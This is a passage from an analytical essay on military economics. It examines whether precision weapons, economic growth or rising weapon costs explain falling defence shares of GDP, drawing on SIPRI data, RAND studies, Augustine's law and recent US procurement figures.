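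The advantage depends on what guided bombs replace. In the NATO air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, aircraft used an average of 2.8 guided weapons or 6.6 unguided bombs to destroy each aim point. At the invented prices, the guided weapons would cost $56,000 per aim point and the unguided bombs $13,200. The comparison is unequal, because planners probably used guided weapons on the harder targets. But by then, aircraft with computerised sights could drop even unguided bombs fairly accurately, so guidance saved fewer bombs than it would have in 1944. NATO also paid for guidance because accurate weapons let pilots attack targets near civilians and reduce the number of flights over enemy defences.

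Damage figures from the Gulf War also need careful reading. Laser-guided bombs made up 4.3 per cent of the tonnage that American aircraft dropped, and received credit for about 75 per cent of the serious damage to strategic and operational targets. These figures compare all the bombs with damage to only some of the targets, so they can't be taken literally to mean that laser-guided bombs did 67 times as much damage per ton as other bombs. B-52s also dropped large loads of unguided bombs on Iraqi troops, who feared the B-52s more than any other attacker, according to Hallion. Guided bombs offer little advantage against troops spread over a wide area.

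After 1991, guided weapons became standard. They made up 69 per cent of the weapons NATO used in Bosnia and about 75 per cent of the bombs dropped in Afghanistan, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2003). Just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon said it planned to strike ten times as many targets on the first day as in 1991, with fewer than half the aircraft. These were only planned figures, but they imply a twentyfold increase in targets per aircraft.

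However, bombing accuracy did not follow Moore's law. The number of bombs needed per target fell from 9,070 in 1944 to one in 1991, which is about 13 halvings, or one every three and a half years. Halving every 18 months would have meant 31 halvings. More importantly, the number cannot fall below one.

The weight of bombs needed to bring down a bridge span fell sharply, then levelled off in the 1990s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that F-4s needed 12.5 tons in 1972, 95 per cent less than in the Second World War, which implies an earlier figure of about 250 tons. F-117s needed four tons in 1991, and B-2s still needed four tons in 1999. The B-2's satellite-guided bombs were an improvement because they worked in any weather, whereas clouds can block a laser. Later gains had to come from other changes, such as smaller bombs that let one aircraft attack more targets.

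### Stealth, sensors and communications

Stealth reduces the number of aircraft needed to get accurate bombs to a defended target. A conventional raid on a defended city needs fighters to protect the bombers, aircraft to jam enemy radars and others to attack missile batteries. A stealth aircraft needs much less support because its shape and coating reflect little radar energy back to the enemy. It costs more than a conventional aircraft, but the raid saves money by needing fewer escorts. That saving lasts only while the enemy's radars remain inadequate, and Serbian forces shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999.

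Older aircraft could instead attack from a distance. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how the US Air Force responded to the Gulf War by fitting nearly all its fighters to use laser-guided bombs, distributing more night-vision equipment and introducing cheap satellite-guided weapons. Much of the improvement therefore came from equipping aircraft the Air Force already owned, which is one way capability can rise faster than one would expect from the price of new aircraft.

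Forces need sensors and communications to find targets. Hallion describes a scenario from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which guerrillas move heavy weapons by truck. A radar aircraft detects the traffic and directs a drone to it. The drone follows the trucks with a heat-sensing camera, then, when they enter a forest, with a radar that can detect them through the leaves. Aircraft drop ground sensors near where the trucks stop, and distant operators use them to confirm that the people there are hostile before a strike aircraft attacks. Without the radar aircraft, the drone and the links between them, commanders might have had to search or bomb the whole forest.

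Such systems save bombs and soldiers, but their cost is not included in the price of a bomb. They can also fail to find targets. Before the Gulf War, American planners knew of two nuclear sites in Iraq, and they identified seven more during the war. Inspectors later found that the programme had 68 sites. The bombs were accurate enough to destroy the sites the planners had found, but most of the programme escaped attack because the planners did not know where it was.

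### The US offset strategies

An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's larger numbers. The United States adopted its first in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower's administration judged that matching the Soviet army soldier for soldier would cost too much and relied instead on the threat of nuclear retaliation. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, which made that threat less credible. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, then backed a second offset based on precision. Airborne radars would find Soviet tank columns far behind the front, guided weapons would destroy them, and stealth aircraft would get past Soviet air defences.

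Robertson and Yuan point out that governments often adopted such strategies to save money on conventional weapons and personnel. The saving is relative to the cost of matching the enemy's numbers, so a budget can still rise. The US defence share rose between 1979 and 1986, while the military was developing and buying the weapons of the second offset. It reached its 1999 low only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The new weapons may have made it easier to keep a strong force on the smaller budget, but they did not reduce the budget while the Soviet Union was still a rival.

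Nuclear weapons also show how hard it is to separate the effect of cheaper capability on spending from that of reduced danger. In Fearon's account, they lower spending because the major powers no longer fear invasion, while in Robertson and Yuan's they replace more expensive conventional forces. Both accounts predict smaller armies, and the same weapons can have both effects.

### Whether cheaper capability lowers spending

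Even if technology has made capability cheaper, states may not spend less on it. Suppose a state spends 4 per cent of GDP on defence and the price of capability halves. If the state keeps the same capability, its share falls to 2 per cent. If it buys 50 per cent more capability, the share falls to 3 per cent, and if it buys twice as much, the share stays at 4 per cent. Childs's computer analogy illustrates the last case. Computers became far cheaper, but people and firms bought so many more that spending on computing did not collapse.

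The technological explanation therefore works only if states also have a fairly fixed idea of how much capability is enough. This is plausible for a state that mainly wants to deter invasion and whose neighbours are not improving their forces, but less plausible for rivals, because how much each side needs depends on what the other has. If both sides can buy the same technology, each may need more of it just to keep its position.

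Cheap weapons on one side can also make defence more expensive for the other. In October 1967 an Egyptian missile boat sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with four Soviet-made Styx missiles. Soviet investment in such weapons, together with the growth of the Soviet fleet, led the US Navy to buy F-14 fighters with long-range missiles, the Aegis radar system and new guns and missiles to protect its ships. The Navy paid far more for protection than before, but Hallion judged that these defences had at best kept up with the threat.

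## The view that economic growth explains the pattern

Singapore paid for its frigates and fighters with a defence budget that grew because its economy grew, and economic growth may also explain the wider pattern. A richer state can buy more military capability with the same share of GDP, or even a smaller one, when the threats it faces and the price of weapons haven't changed.

### China's constant share

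China is the clearest example. Its defence share stayed at 1.7 per cent of GDP between 2016 and 2025, while its economy and its real military spending both grew by 62 per cent, or about 5.5 per cent a year. Without economic growth, the same increase in spending would have raised the share to about 2.8 per cent, and the money would have had to come out of consumption, investment or other public spending.

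Chinese military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run in SIPRI's database. In 2025 China was testing prototypes of two new combat aircraft, and its H-20 bomber reached initial operational capability. Someone looking only at the share of GDP would have noticed no change. The spending estimates are uncertain, and they convert China's budget at market exchange rates, which understate what it buys at Chinese pay and prices. But the growth in spending is large enough to be clear despite both problems.

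Elsewhere, defence spending fell as a share of GDP while budgets grew. Of the 40 countries that spent the most in 2025, twelve spent a smaller share of GDP than in 2016, but eleven of those twelve spent more in real terms. India's share fell from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent while its real spending rose by 39 per cent. Viet Nam's share fell from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent while its real spending rose by 49 per cent. The exception was Iran, whose real spending fell by less than 1 per cent.

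### Why a richer country might spend a smaller share

Growth explains how a state can lower its defence share and still spend more, but not why a government would lower the share. If military budgets always kept pace with the economy, as China's has, shares would never fall. Growth reduces the share only if governments want defence spending to grow more slowly than income.

Winecoff suggested in *Global Trends in Militarization Needs Global Explanations* that the reason is diminishing returns to security. The ten-trillionth dollar spent on defence buys less security than the ten-millionth, so rich countries should on average spend smaller shares of GDP than poor ones. A country's borders do not get longer when its economy doubles, so a force already large enough to guard them may need only modest additions.

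Economists describe this with an income elasticity, the percentage by which spending rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below one, spending falls as a share of GDP as the economy grows. In the United States, long-run GDP growth has been about 3.1 per cent a year, while the defence share has shrunk by 1.8 per cent a year. Together these figures imply that real defence spending grew by roughly 1.2 per cent a year, an elasticity of about 0.4.

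That number summarises the record but doesn't explain it, because it includes the effects of the Cold War's end and every other influence on spending. If the elasticity were a constant 0.4, the share would also fall steadily as the economy grew. Instead, despite economic growth, the US share rose between 1979 and 1986 and between 1999 and 2010, and the world share has risen since 2016. Diminishing returns are also a less convincing explanation for rivals, because an opponent whose economy doubles too can afford twice the force.

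### Splitting growth from policy

Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used a simple method to separate the effect of growth from the effect of governments' choices. Steil and Walker, in *Can the U.S. Afford Global Military Supremacy?*, attributed changes in US military spending relative to the rest of the world to four factors:

US spending ÷ foreign spending = (US defence share × US GDP) ÷ (foreign defence share × foreign GDP)

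The growth effect is the difference between US and foreign GDP growth. The policy effect is the difference between the changes in US and foreign defence shares.

Walker (2014) applied the method to five-year periods from 1990 in *Trends in U.S. Military Spending*. Real US spending fell by a third in the 1990s, but the US portion of world military spending fell by only six percentage points, because other countries, particularly Russia, were also cutting. The growth effect was close to zero, since the US economy roughly kept pace with the world's. After 2000, faster growth abroad reduced the US portion of the world total, while the United States offset some of that effect by spending a larger share of its GDP on defence after the attacks of September 2001.

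Steil and Walker considered the US gains unsustainable. An economy can keep growing, but defence's share of it cannot rise for ever, and any increase takes money from other uses. Walker expected the US portion of world spending to decline unless Americans felt a new sense of insecurity. That portion was over 40 per cent when Steil and Walker wrote, and SIPRI put it at 33 per cent in 2025.

The method can also compare the United States with China. The GDP figures below follow from SIPRI's spending and share figures.

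| Change, 2016–2025 | United States | China | US relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | +22% | +62% | −25% |
| Defence share of GDP | −9% | 0% | −9% |
| Real military spending | +11% | +62% | −31% |

About three-quarters of the US decline relative to China came from slower US growth and a quarter from the lower US defence share. Because SIPRI rounds the defence shares, the part due to growth could be anything from about half to nearly all.

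The second term, the "policy effect", includes any change in a defence share, even one that policy didn't cause. For example, the method would count the rise in Japan's share in 2020 as a policy of arming, although the rise came from a recession.

### Growing economies before the Second World War

If growth alone led states to arm, the countries that industrialised quickly in the late nineteenth century should have armed as they grew. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, examined France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States from 1870 to 1939.

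Castillo and colleagues found no general tendency for military spending to rise with output or with its growth rate, even allowing for delays of several years. The best predictor was the previous year's spending, as Böhmelt and Bove later found in modern data. In the peacetime years before 1914, France, Germany and the United States did not devote a dramatically larger share of their growing output to their armed forces, but Japan more than doubled its share. Between the wars, military spending rose sharply everywhere except in the United States, despite a world recession for part of that time.

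They then looked at each country's history in three periods, 15 episodes in all, and considered three motives for arming. A government might arm because growth had given it larger ambitions, because it feared another state, or because an aggressive foreign policy would win it support at home. Only ambition would make growth a sufficient reason to raise the defence share. They judged that fear played a part in 12 of the 15 episodes and ambition in nine. Ambition was the only motive in just three, all before 1891.

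These judgements rest on patchy data, with iron and steel production used in place of national output for Russia. The study is also about whether defence shares rise when a country industrialises, and rich countries may behave differently. Still, it suggests that growth gives a government the means to arm, but that fear has more influence on whether it does.

### Why rising wages replace soldiers with equipment

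Growth also changes what a defence budget buys. Walker compared countries' military spending with the size of their forces and found that countries that spent more had more equipment but not consistently more people. A million dollars hires fewer soldiers in the United States than in Russia or China. Within the United States, military pay and benefits in the regular budget rose by almost 80 per cent between fiscal 2001 and the mid-2010s, while the number of service members fell by almost 6 per cent.

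Adams (2024), in *The rise and fall of armies*, built this substitution into an economic model of why armies grew for centuries and then shrank. The data on soldiers and military spending cover up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007. For earlier centuries, Adams used estimates of European army sizes that the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin published in 1937. These cover only wartime armies, so Adams scaled them to match the modern records for the years when the two overlap. The proportion of the population in uniform rose for about 900 years, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since.

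Adams attributes the rise to growing productivity in farming and other work. A poor country needs most of its workers to grow enough to eat, which leaves few people and little output for war. As productivity grows, the country can support both more soldiers and more equipment.

The decline comes from the cost of people. In the model, a soldier costs the country whatever that person would have produced as a civilian. Suppose a worker produces one unit of goods a year and a piece of equipment costs one unit. Employing a soldier for a year then costs as much as buying the equipment. If productivity rises tenfold, the equipment still costs one unit, but the soldier costs ten. Equipment has become cheaper relative to soldiers without any improvement specific to weapons.

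How far an army responds depends on how easily equipment can do soldiers' work. Adams combines the two with a standard formula in economics:

military power = [α × soldiers^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−α) × equipment^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here α is the weight on soldiers and ε is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which equipment per soldier rises when soldiers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to equipment. The table shows what happens if the relative cost of a soldier doubles.

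| Elasticity of substitution | Equipment per soldier | Spending on equipment relative to spending on soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as much | 1.15 times as much |

Armies buy more equipment per soldier in all three cases. But equipment takes a growing share of the military budget only when the elasticity is above one. That is also the only case in which the proportion of people in uniform keeps falling towards zero as the country gets richer.

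Adams estimates the elasticity of substitution between equipment and soldiers at between 1.15 and 1.24. He bases this on each country's defence share of GDP divided by the proportion of its population in uniform, a ratio that rises with income. The slopes in the paper's table, 0.11 and 0.18, would imply slightly lower elasticities of 1.11 and 1.18. On any of these figures, spending shifts slowly towards equipment as soldiers become more expensive. At an elasticity of 1.2, soldiers would have to become 32 times as expensive relative to equipment before the ratio of equipment spending to spending on soldiers doubled.

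It is also uncertain whether the elasticity is above one. Adams notes that the spending records include soldiers' pay for some countries but not for others. Adams also cites earlier estimates that put the elasticity above one but declining over time for the United States, and at one for the United Kingdom.

### Railways and missiles as an alternative

Income may not be the main reason armies shrank. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that specific inventions created the mass army and later ones made it obsolete. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved, but railways could keep one fed. Late in the twentieth century, guided weapons let states deliver explosives accurately from far away, which made huge armies less useful.

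Onorato and colleagues tested this on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using only years when those states were at war. After 1859, when France first made major military use of railways, the great powers mobilised on average 2.1 percentage points more of their populations. After 1970, about when modern cruise missiles appeared, they mobilised 2.0 percentage points less. Countries with longer railway networks had larger armies, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer people. Once the researchers controlled for these technologies, GDP per person had no clear effect on mobilisation.

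The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Few wars after 1970 involved great powers, and cruise missiles arrived alongside nuclear weapons and other ways of striking from a distance, so the missile result probably reflects all of them. The two accounts are compatible, because rising wages give a government a reason to replace soldiers and guided weapons make it possible to do so. But both accounts concern the number of people in uniform, which can fall without reducing the military's burden on the economy.

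### Why substitution does not lower the burden

In Adams's model, the proportion of people in uniform tends to zero as income rises, but the share of income spent on the military levels off because the money saved on soldiers goes into equipment. (The fall to zero is partly a result of the model's formula, and Adams notes that assuming a minimum number of soldiers would remove it.) Replacing soldiers with equipment therefore cannot by itself explain a falling defence share.

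The military share levels off because growth increases what the two sides are fighting over. In the model's simplest case, two equal countries can contest all of each other's surplus output, and each wins a portion equal to its portion of total military power. Suppose each produces 100 units and is rich enough that food and soldiers take up a negligible part of income. Each spends 50 on equipment, and they divide the remaining 100 equally. If one country spent 51, it would win about 50.5 per cent of the remaining output, but only 99 units would remain, so it would gain nothing. If both economies double, each country spends 100 and keeps 100, so the military share is still half.

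No country spends half its income on defence in peacetime. The model produces such a high share because its two countries always fight, everything is at stake, and neither considers the future. Adams gets lower shares by having them interact repeatedly, which gives each a reason for restraint, as in Fearon's model.

Faster growth helps to sustain that restraint because it makes future income more valuable. Suppose neither country has any arms, and one can seize everything for a single period but would then receive nothing for the next two. Attacking brings two periods' worth of income at once, while peace brings one period's income now and the income of the next two periods later. Peace is the better choice if the government values each period's income at least 62 per cent as much as the previous period's. A government that values a given amount 60 per cent as much when it arrives one period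 later would attack if income were constant. If income grew by 5 per cent a period, it would value each period's income 63 per cent as much as the previous period's and would keep the peace.

This means that a higher growth rate can reduce the defence burden. In the long run, a country that grows steadily at 3 per cent a year would spend a smaller share of GDP on defence than one that grows at 1 per cent, but its share would not keep falling merely because it was getting richer.

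Historically, the defence share does not clearly fall as income rises either, and Adams calls the evidence on the long-run trend mixed. In the curve fitted to all years, the share rises with income above roughly $1,000 a person at 1990 prices. It rises and then falls only when Adams restricts the data to countries at war.

### Countries richer than their opponents

Adams did find one respect in which wealth goes with a smaller military share. Among countries at war, those with a larger GDP relative to their opponents' devoted smaller shares of their output and population to the military, after allowing for income per person. The elasticity was between −0.10 and −0.14. At −0.14, a country with twice its opponents' GDP would spend a share about 9 per cent smaller than a country with the same GDP as its opponents, for example 4.5 per cent of GDP instead of 5. With ten times their GDP, its share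 would be about 28 per cent smaller.

In the model, a much richer country can outspend its opponent with a modest part of its income, and it gains little from more arms once it holds most of what the two are fighting over.

The finding rests on 545 to 589 yearly observations of countries at war, and it may not apply to peacetime budgets. The effect on spending almost disappears without the adjustment for income per person. The adjusted results also run against the simple growth explanation, because among countries equally matched with their opponents, one with twice the income per person of another spent a share of GDP about 50 per cent larger. The relative effect survives other checks. When Adams compared each country only with itself at other times, the elasticity for spending was −0.26.

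Even that larger estimate cannot explain the fall in the world defence share from 6 to 2.2 per cent of GDP. To produce a fall that large, the typical country would have had to become nearly 50 times as rich relative to its opponents, or more than a thousand times as rich if the elasticity were −0.14. Countries also cannot all become richer relative to one another.

Relative to China's, US GDP shrank by about a quarter between 2016 and 2025. If the wartime estimate of −0.14 applied to a peacetime rivalry, this should have raised the US defence share slightly, from 3.4 to about 3.5 per cent of GDP, but the share fell to 3.1 per cent.

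## The view that weapons are getting dearer and forces thinner

The explanations based on cheaper technology and economic growth both assume that armed forces stayed strong while the defence share fell. Critics of Western procurement doubt this. They argue that each generation of weapons costs so much more than the last that states buy fewer, keep old ones for longer and spend less on the missiles they would need in a long war. A state with a low defence share may then own some of the world's best aircraft but have too few to withstand losses.

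The Stimson Center's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral* gives three examples. The US military got 21 of the 132 B-2 bombers it had planned to buy, 187 of the 750 F-22 fighters and three of the 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers.

Cutting an order raises the price of each remaining weapon, because the cost of development is spread over fewer of them. *Defence investment cost escalation* (Hove and Lillekvelland, 2015), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reproduces estimates that an F-22 cost $200 million to build and $381 million with development included, in 2011 prices. The difference of $181 million per aircraft, multiplied by the 187 aircraft, puts the cost of development at about $34 billion. If 750 had been built, development would have added only $45 million to each, bringing the total to $245 million, even if the longer production run had brought no other savings.

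Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military spending, points out that the Navy's active fleet fell from 559 ships in 1975 to 296 more recently, while the Pentagon's base budget grew by more than 60 per cent after inflation. Starting from 1975 exaggerates the growth in spending, because defence spending was low that year, but the fleet is smaller than it was at any time in the Cold War.

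### Augustine's law

The best-known version of the argument comes from Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official who later ran Lockheed Martin. In a 1979 study, he found that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, or 12 per cent a year. Budgets had grown more slowly. If both trends continued, the entire US defence budget would buy only one aircraft in 2054.

The extrapolation compares exponential growth in aircraft prices with exponential growth in the budget. If prices rise by 12 per cent a year and the budget by 5 per cent, the number of aircraft the budget can buy falls by about 6 per cent a year and halves roughly every 11 years.

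Augustine's prices included general inflation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production* put the rise in US fighter prices at about 7 per cent a year after adjusting for inflation and smaller orders, which is still enough to double the price every decade. Fighter prices in other NATO countries rose at about the same rate.

*Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that prices have kept rising rapidly, but its figures suggest a slower rise than Augustine's. The F-35 cost an average of $140 million by 2016, and Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, expected the service's next crewed fighter to cost $300 million. If that price rose tenfold every 20 years from 2024, a fighter would cost about $9.5 billion in 2054, and a budget of $1 trillion would buy about a hundred. Hove and Lillekvelland also found that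 fighter prices have risen more slowly since 1970.

### RAND's studies of ships and aircraft

RAND published studies of US military ship prices in 2006 and aircraft prices in 2008. In Hove and Lillekvelland's table of the results, aircraft prices rose by 6.7 to 11.6 per cent a year, depending on the type, and ship prices by 7.4 to 10.8 per cent. These rates include inflation, and consumer prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year. Fighter prices rose by 7.6 per cent a year, or about 3.2 per cent in real terms, and the prices of destroyers and other surface combatants rose by 10.7 per cent, or about 6.1 per cent in real terms.

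The researchers divided the causes into economic ones, such as wages and the price of materials, and customer-driven ones, such as demands for better performance. Between the F-15A of 1975 and the F-22A of 2005, economic causes added about 3.5 per cent a year to the price. Consumer prices rose faster than that, so wages and materials cannot explain why the F-22 cost more in real terms.

RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) points instead to demands for stealth and lower weight, and to regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), an article about the study, illustrates the growth in complexity. The F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems and used software to manage 40 per cent of its functions, while the F-35 has 130 and uses software for more than 90 per cent.

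Economic causes mattered somewhat more for ships. According to CBO's *Shipbuilding Composite Index* (2024), the Navy's cost estimates assume that building the same ship again will cost the same after inflation, but the prices of shipyard labour and materials tend to rise faster than those of other goods and services. Part of the increase in ship costs therefore buys no improvement. Defense Industry Daily's *Why Are US Shipbuilding Costs Rising?* reports that the ship study suggested limiting new features but acknowledged a military drawback, because the Navy wants to stay ahead of its competitors.

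Unit cost escalation, the real rise in price from one generation of a weapon to the next, is different from an overrun, in which a weapon costs more than estimated. *The State of U.S. Shipbuilding* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports overruns of 54 per cent in the Zumwalt programme and 27 per cent on the first Ford-class aircraft carrier. O'Rourke, a naval specialist at the Congressional Research Service, mainly blames unrealistically low estimates, which help officials win approval for new ships. Overruns can also thin a fleet, because they leave less money for later ships.

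### How much of the increase pays for better weapons

Hove and Lillekvelland collected about 280 prices for ten types of weapon, some from as early as the nineteenth century. They first estimated how fast prices had risen above inflation:

log(price) = α + β × year

Here β is roughly the yearly rate of escalation. They then added characteristics such as weight, range and speed, and also the number produced. If better performance and shorter production runs explain the increase, β should fall.

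| Weapon | Yearly rise above inflation | Rise after allowing for characteristics and numbers produced |
|---|---|---|
| Transport aircraft | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Fighter aircraft | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Submarines | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Helicopters | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Frigates | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Main battle tanks | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Small arms | 1.2% | not estimated |

The measured characteristics and production numbers account for a little under half of the rise in fighter prices and about two-thirds of the rise in frigate prices. Eskew reports in *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length* that Augustine had argued fighter costs rose with time more than with technical improvements. The fighter result gives this some support, since more than half of the rise is unexplained. But the data contain no measure of stealth, so some of the unexplained rise probably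 also paid for quality. The prices are also inconsistent, because some public figures include development costs and others don't.

### Pay that keeps up with the civilian economy

Defence gets more expensive partly because military pay is subject to Baumol's cost disease. The Economist's *The chronic problem of exorbitantly expensive weapons is becoming acute* (2010) notes that a volunteer army has to offer competitive pay. Military pay therefore has to follow civilian wages, whether or not soldiers have become more effective.

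Some evidence for Baumol's theory comes from Norway. A 2018 study by Borge and colleagues, cited in Reilley's work on the US defence price index, found that manufacturing productivity explained most of the variation in the relative cost of Norwegian defence. The theory predicts this because productivity gains in factories push up wages in other sectors too.

Rising pay alone has a modest effect on the total cost of a force, however. If a third of a defence budget goes on pay, and pay rises 2 per cent a year faster than inflation, the same force becomes about 0.7 per cent more expensive each year, which is a tenth of the rate at which the price of fighters has risen.

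### Competition in which only the best weapon counts

*Investment cost escalation* (Hove and Lillekvelland, 2016) reviews earlier research, which identified competition as the main cause of rising costs. A fighter is valuable because it can beat the enemy's fighter, so an unchanged aircraft loses value when the enemy's improves.

Their 2015 report compares this to a tournament. A state chooses how much to invest in a weapon, μ, knowing that investment raises its probability of winning, P. Winning is worth W₁, losing is worth W₂, and the investment costs C(μ). The state should keep investing until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain:

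C′(μ) = (∂P/∂μ) × (W₁ − W₂)

Suppose control of the air is worth $100 billion to a state at war. An upgrade that raises its chance of winning control by one percentage point is worth $1 billion. If having better trucks than the enemy is worth $1 billion, an upgrade that raises the chance of having them by one percentage point is worth $10 million. The model therefore predicts very expensive fighters and ordinary trucks. Prices keep rising because the rival makes the same calculation, and each side's upgrade gives the other a reason to pay for another.

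Consumer goods don't have this problem. A household can replace an old television with a larger, sharper one for the same price and enjoy it whatever the neighbours own. CSIS cites a 2009 study by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no increase in price.

CSIS draws a different lesson from this comparison, blaming the way the Pentagon buys weapons, including the small number of suppliers and contracts that reimburse a firm's costs and add a fee. It cites the Falcon 9 rocket as evidence that better purchasing can cut costs. A government cost model estimated that developing the rocket under normal NASA management would cost almost $4 billion. SpaceX had spent $400 million, including the cost of an earlier rocket. But a launch is valuable even if a rival has a better rocket, so this example doesn't show that fighters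 could become ten times cheaper and still stay ahead of the enemy's.

Uncrewed aircraft may also become more expensive. The Air Force's programme for drones that fly alongside fighters grew out of an earlier project that aimed for $3 million an aircraft. Kendall later estimated $25–30 million each. CSIS warns that the programme could follow earlier ones in pursuing performance regardless of cost.

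### "Lockheed's law" and the cost of an effect

*Can the West build up its armed forces on the cheap?* (2023), a Free exchange column in The Economist, denied that defence suffers from cost disease and called the opposite tendency "Lockheed's law", after the arms manufacturer. It argued that only a third of US defence spending goes on salaries, and that the firms making military equipment have no trouble raising productivity. By official US price indices, missiles of a given quality have become about 30 per cent cheaper since the 1970s.

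Robertson and Yuan's reply, that a dearer aircraft may still be cheaper for what it does, can be put in terms of growth rates:

growth in capability per dollar ≈ growth in capability per weapon − growth in cost per weapon

If fighter prices rise by 7 per cent a year after inflation, each new fighter must be twice as capable as one from ten years earlier for capability per dollar to stay constant.

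CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, compares the Navy to a consumer who buys fewer cars but chooses Cadillacs over Chevrolets, at a time when Cadillacs have also improved. Its analysts treat whether the Navy ends up more capable as a separate question.

According to The Economist, the United States spends about as much on military aircraft in cash terms as it did in the mid-1980s, and gets about the same amount of airpower for the money. But the Pentagon bought 300 fighters in 1985 and planned to buy 86 in 2025. For this to be true, if fighters are typical, each one must now provide about three and a half times as much airpower as its 1985 counterpart. That is plausible for strikes on defended targets, but less so for patrols, because an aircraft can patrol only one place at a time.

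### How the national accounts measure military quality

The price indices come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. Its statisticians try to separate price increases for the same weapon from increases that reflect improvements. When a model stays in production, they can track its price from year to year and subtract the cost of any change in specification.

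Suppose a fighter costs $50 million one year and $56 million the next, with a new radar that costs $4 million. The statisticians attribute $4 million of the increase to quality and record the other $2 million as a price increase of 4 per cent. The accounts therefore show a rise in real spending on aircraft, even though the number delivered is the same.

This does not work when an entirely new aircraft replaces an old one. In *Using Cost Estimating Relationships to Develop a Price Index for Tactical Aircraft*, Horowitz, Harmon and Levine instead use the formulas with which analysts predict an aircraft's cost from its characteristics. Such an index counts as inflation only the part of a price increase that the characteristics cannot explain. Hove and Lillekvelland's adjusted rates follow the same logic.

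Valuing an improvement at its cost can badly misstate its military worth. The index understates the gain if the $4 million radar lets a pilot shoot down twice as many enemy aircraft, and it records an improvement even if the radar never works properly.

Neither approach takes account of the enemy. Hove and Lillekvelland describe a study of battleships in which guns' power to penetrate armour and armour's ability to resist them both rose fourfold. A price index would have recorded both improvements, even though a shell was no more likely to get through. The Economist's column recognises this limit and concludes that only technologies exclusive to the West really help to contain its costs.

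The same point weakens the case that forces have become too thin. If both sides pay rising prices, both buy fewer weapons, and the balance between them need not change. Hove and Lillekvelland cite a similar argument by the defence scholar Malcolm Chalmers. Rising prices are more dangerous when the opponent can avoid them, for example by attacking with cheap drones.

### The size of US forces

US forces are much smaller than in the late Cold War, although real defence spending is near its highest level since the Second World War.

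| Measure | Late Cold War | Recent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy ships | About 590 (1987) | 291 (May 2026) | −51% |
| Fighters bought in a year | 300 (1985) | 86 (2025, planned) | −71% |
| Active-duty personnel | About 2.2 million (1987) | About 1.3 million (2026) | −40% |

The number of fighters in service has fallen less than purchases, because the services keep aircraft for decades. The Air Force's fighter fleet has roughly halved since the end of the Cold War. Its aircraft have also aged, and the average Air Force fighter was already 21.3 years old by 2011 (Niemi 2012, *The F-22 Acquisition Program*). If the Pentagon bought 86 fighters a year and each lasted 30 years, the services would eventually have about 2,600. Buying at the 1985 rate would have given them 9,000.

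We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether price or policy caused the decline. The Soviet Union collapsed during this period, and fighter purchases fell to 24 in 1995, when the United States was cutting defence spending because the threat seemed smaller. But purchases recovered only to 66 in 2005, when defence budgets were high again. Rising prices explain that weak recovery better than they explain the fall in the 1990s.

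The Navy's latest plans involve the same trade-off between the price of ships and their number. Under its 2027 plan, the Navy would spend an average of $39.6 billion a year on new ships, over 30 per cent more than under the previous plan, according to Forecast International's *The Navy's Golden Fleet Has a Price Problem* (2026). Yet the fleet would be smaller than previously planned for nearly all of the next 30 years. Much of the extra money would go to a new class of battleship. CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* estimates that the first would cost about $23 billion and that the 15 planned by 2056 would average slightly more than $18 billion each.

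### Munitions in the 2026 war with Iran

A count of ships and aircraft doesn't show how long they could keep fighting. In 40 days of war with Iran, the United States used half of its high-end air-defence munitions, which include the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles, according to The Economist (2026). At the same rate, the rest would have lasted another 40 days. A defence budget can fund replacements only slowly. For example, if the United States normally bought a tenth of its pre-war stock each year, it would take five years to replace what it had used.

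Better quality is only a limited help with interceptors, because each one can be used only once, whereas an aircraft can fly again the next day. If an enemy has 1,000 missiles and the defender fires two interceptors at each, the defender needs 2,000 interceptors. A more accurate interceptor might need only one shot per missile, which would cut the requirement to 1,000. But if the enemy then built another 1,000 missiles, the defender would need another 1,000 interceptors, however accurate they were.

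The war is strong evidence that US stocks were small for a conflict of this intensity, but without comparable figures for earlier stocks it does not show that they had shrunk since the Cold War. The United States and Israel could still attack Iran with stealth aircraft and long-range missiles, so not every part of the force was short of capability. The Economist concluded that armed forces need to balance a few advanced systems with many more cheap, easily replaceable ones.

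## Which explanation fits the timing across countries

The explanations differ on when defence shares should have fallen and risen, and in which countries. Rearranging the growth identity shows why:

growth in defence share ≈ growth in capability bought − growth in capability per dollar − growth in GDP

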